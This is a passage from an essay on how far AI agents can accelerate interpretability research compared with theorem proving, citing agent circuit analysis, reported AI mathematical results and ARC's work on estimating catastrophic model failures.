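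Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit that adds three numbers, taken from an ordinary Llama model. That result is less reliable because researchers had already published the circuit, and the agent may have recalled it. The agents also started from circuits that others had located.

Mathematics shows what AI can do when the goal is exact. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that logic puzzles like the ones behind the hardness proofs for verification take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Disproving it would not show that P equals NP. A month earlier, MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* described how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems. It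 took days and cost millions of dollars. Two mathematicians had worked on the problem for a year with public models without reaching a full solution.

Interpretability lacks more than labour, so ten thousand agents are unlikely to transform it as quickly as theorem proving. An agent working on a theorem starts with a statement that is either true or false, and others can check its proof. An agent asked to "explain how this model decides whether to refuse" has no such statement to start from. It can produce a thousand explanations overnight, but somebody still has to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined, which gives agents something to optimise. This does not settle how much error to allow, or how freely an explanation may be mapped onto activations.

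The two shortages affect different parts of the work. More agents should help a great deal with describing neurons, replicating papers and searching for counterexamples, because these tasks already have usable tests. In formal verification, narrow properties such as robustness can be stated exactly, so AI could speed up the verifiers, but that alone would not settle how to define deception. The missing standard looks like the more serious obstacle to a full account of a large model.

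ARC is trying to supply such statements. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that the matching sampling principle turned a vague aim into many concrete technical problems, and that progress on those problems has made the aim clearer. ARC hopes eventually to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and train the model to lower the estimate. Agents could help with each of the technical problems now. Somebody would still have to define a catastrophic failure precisely enough to estimate its probability, and describe the inputs the model will receive.
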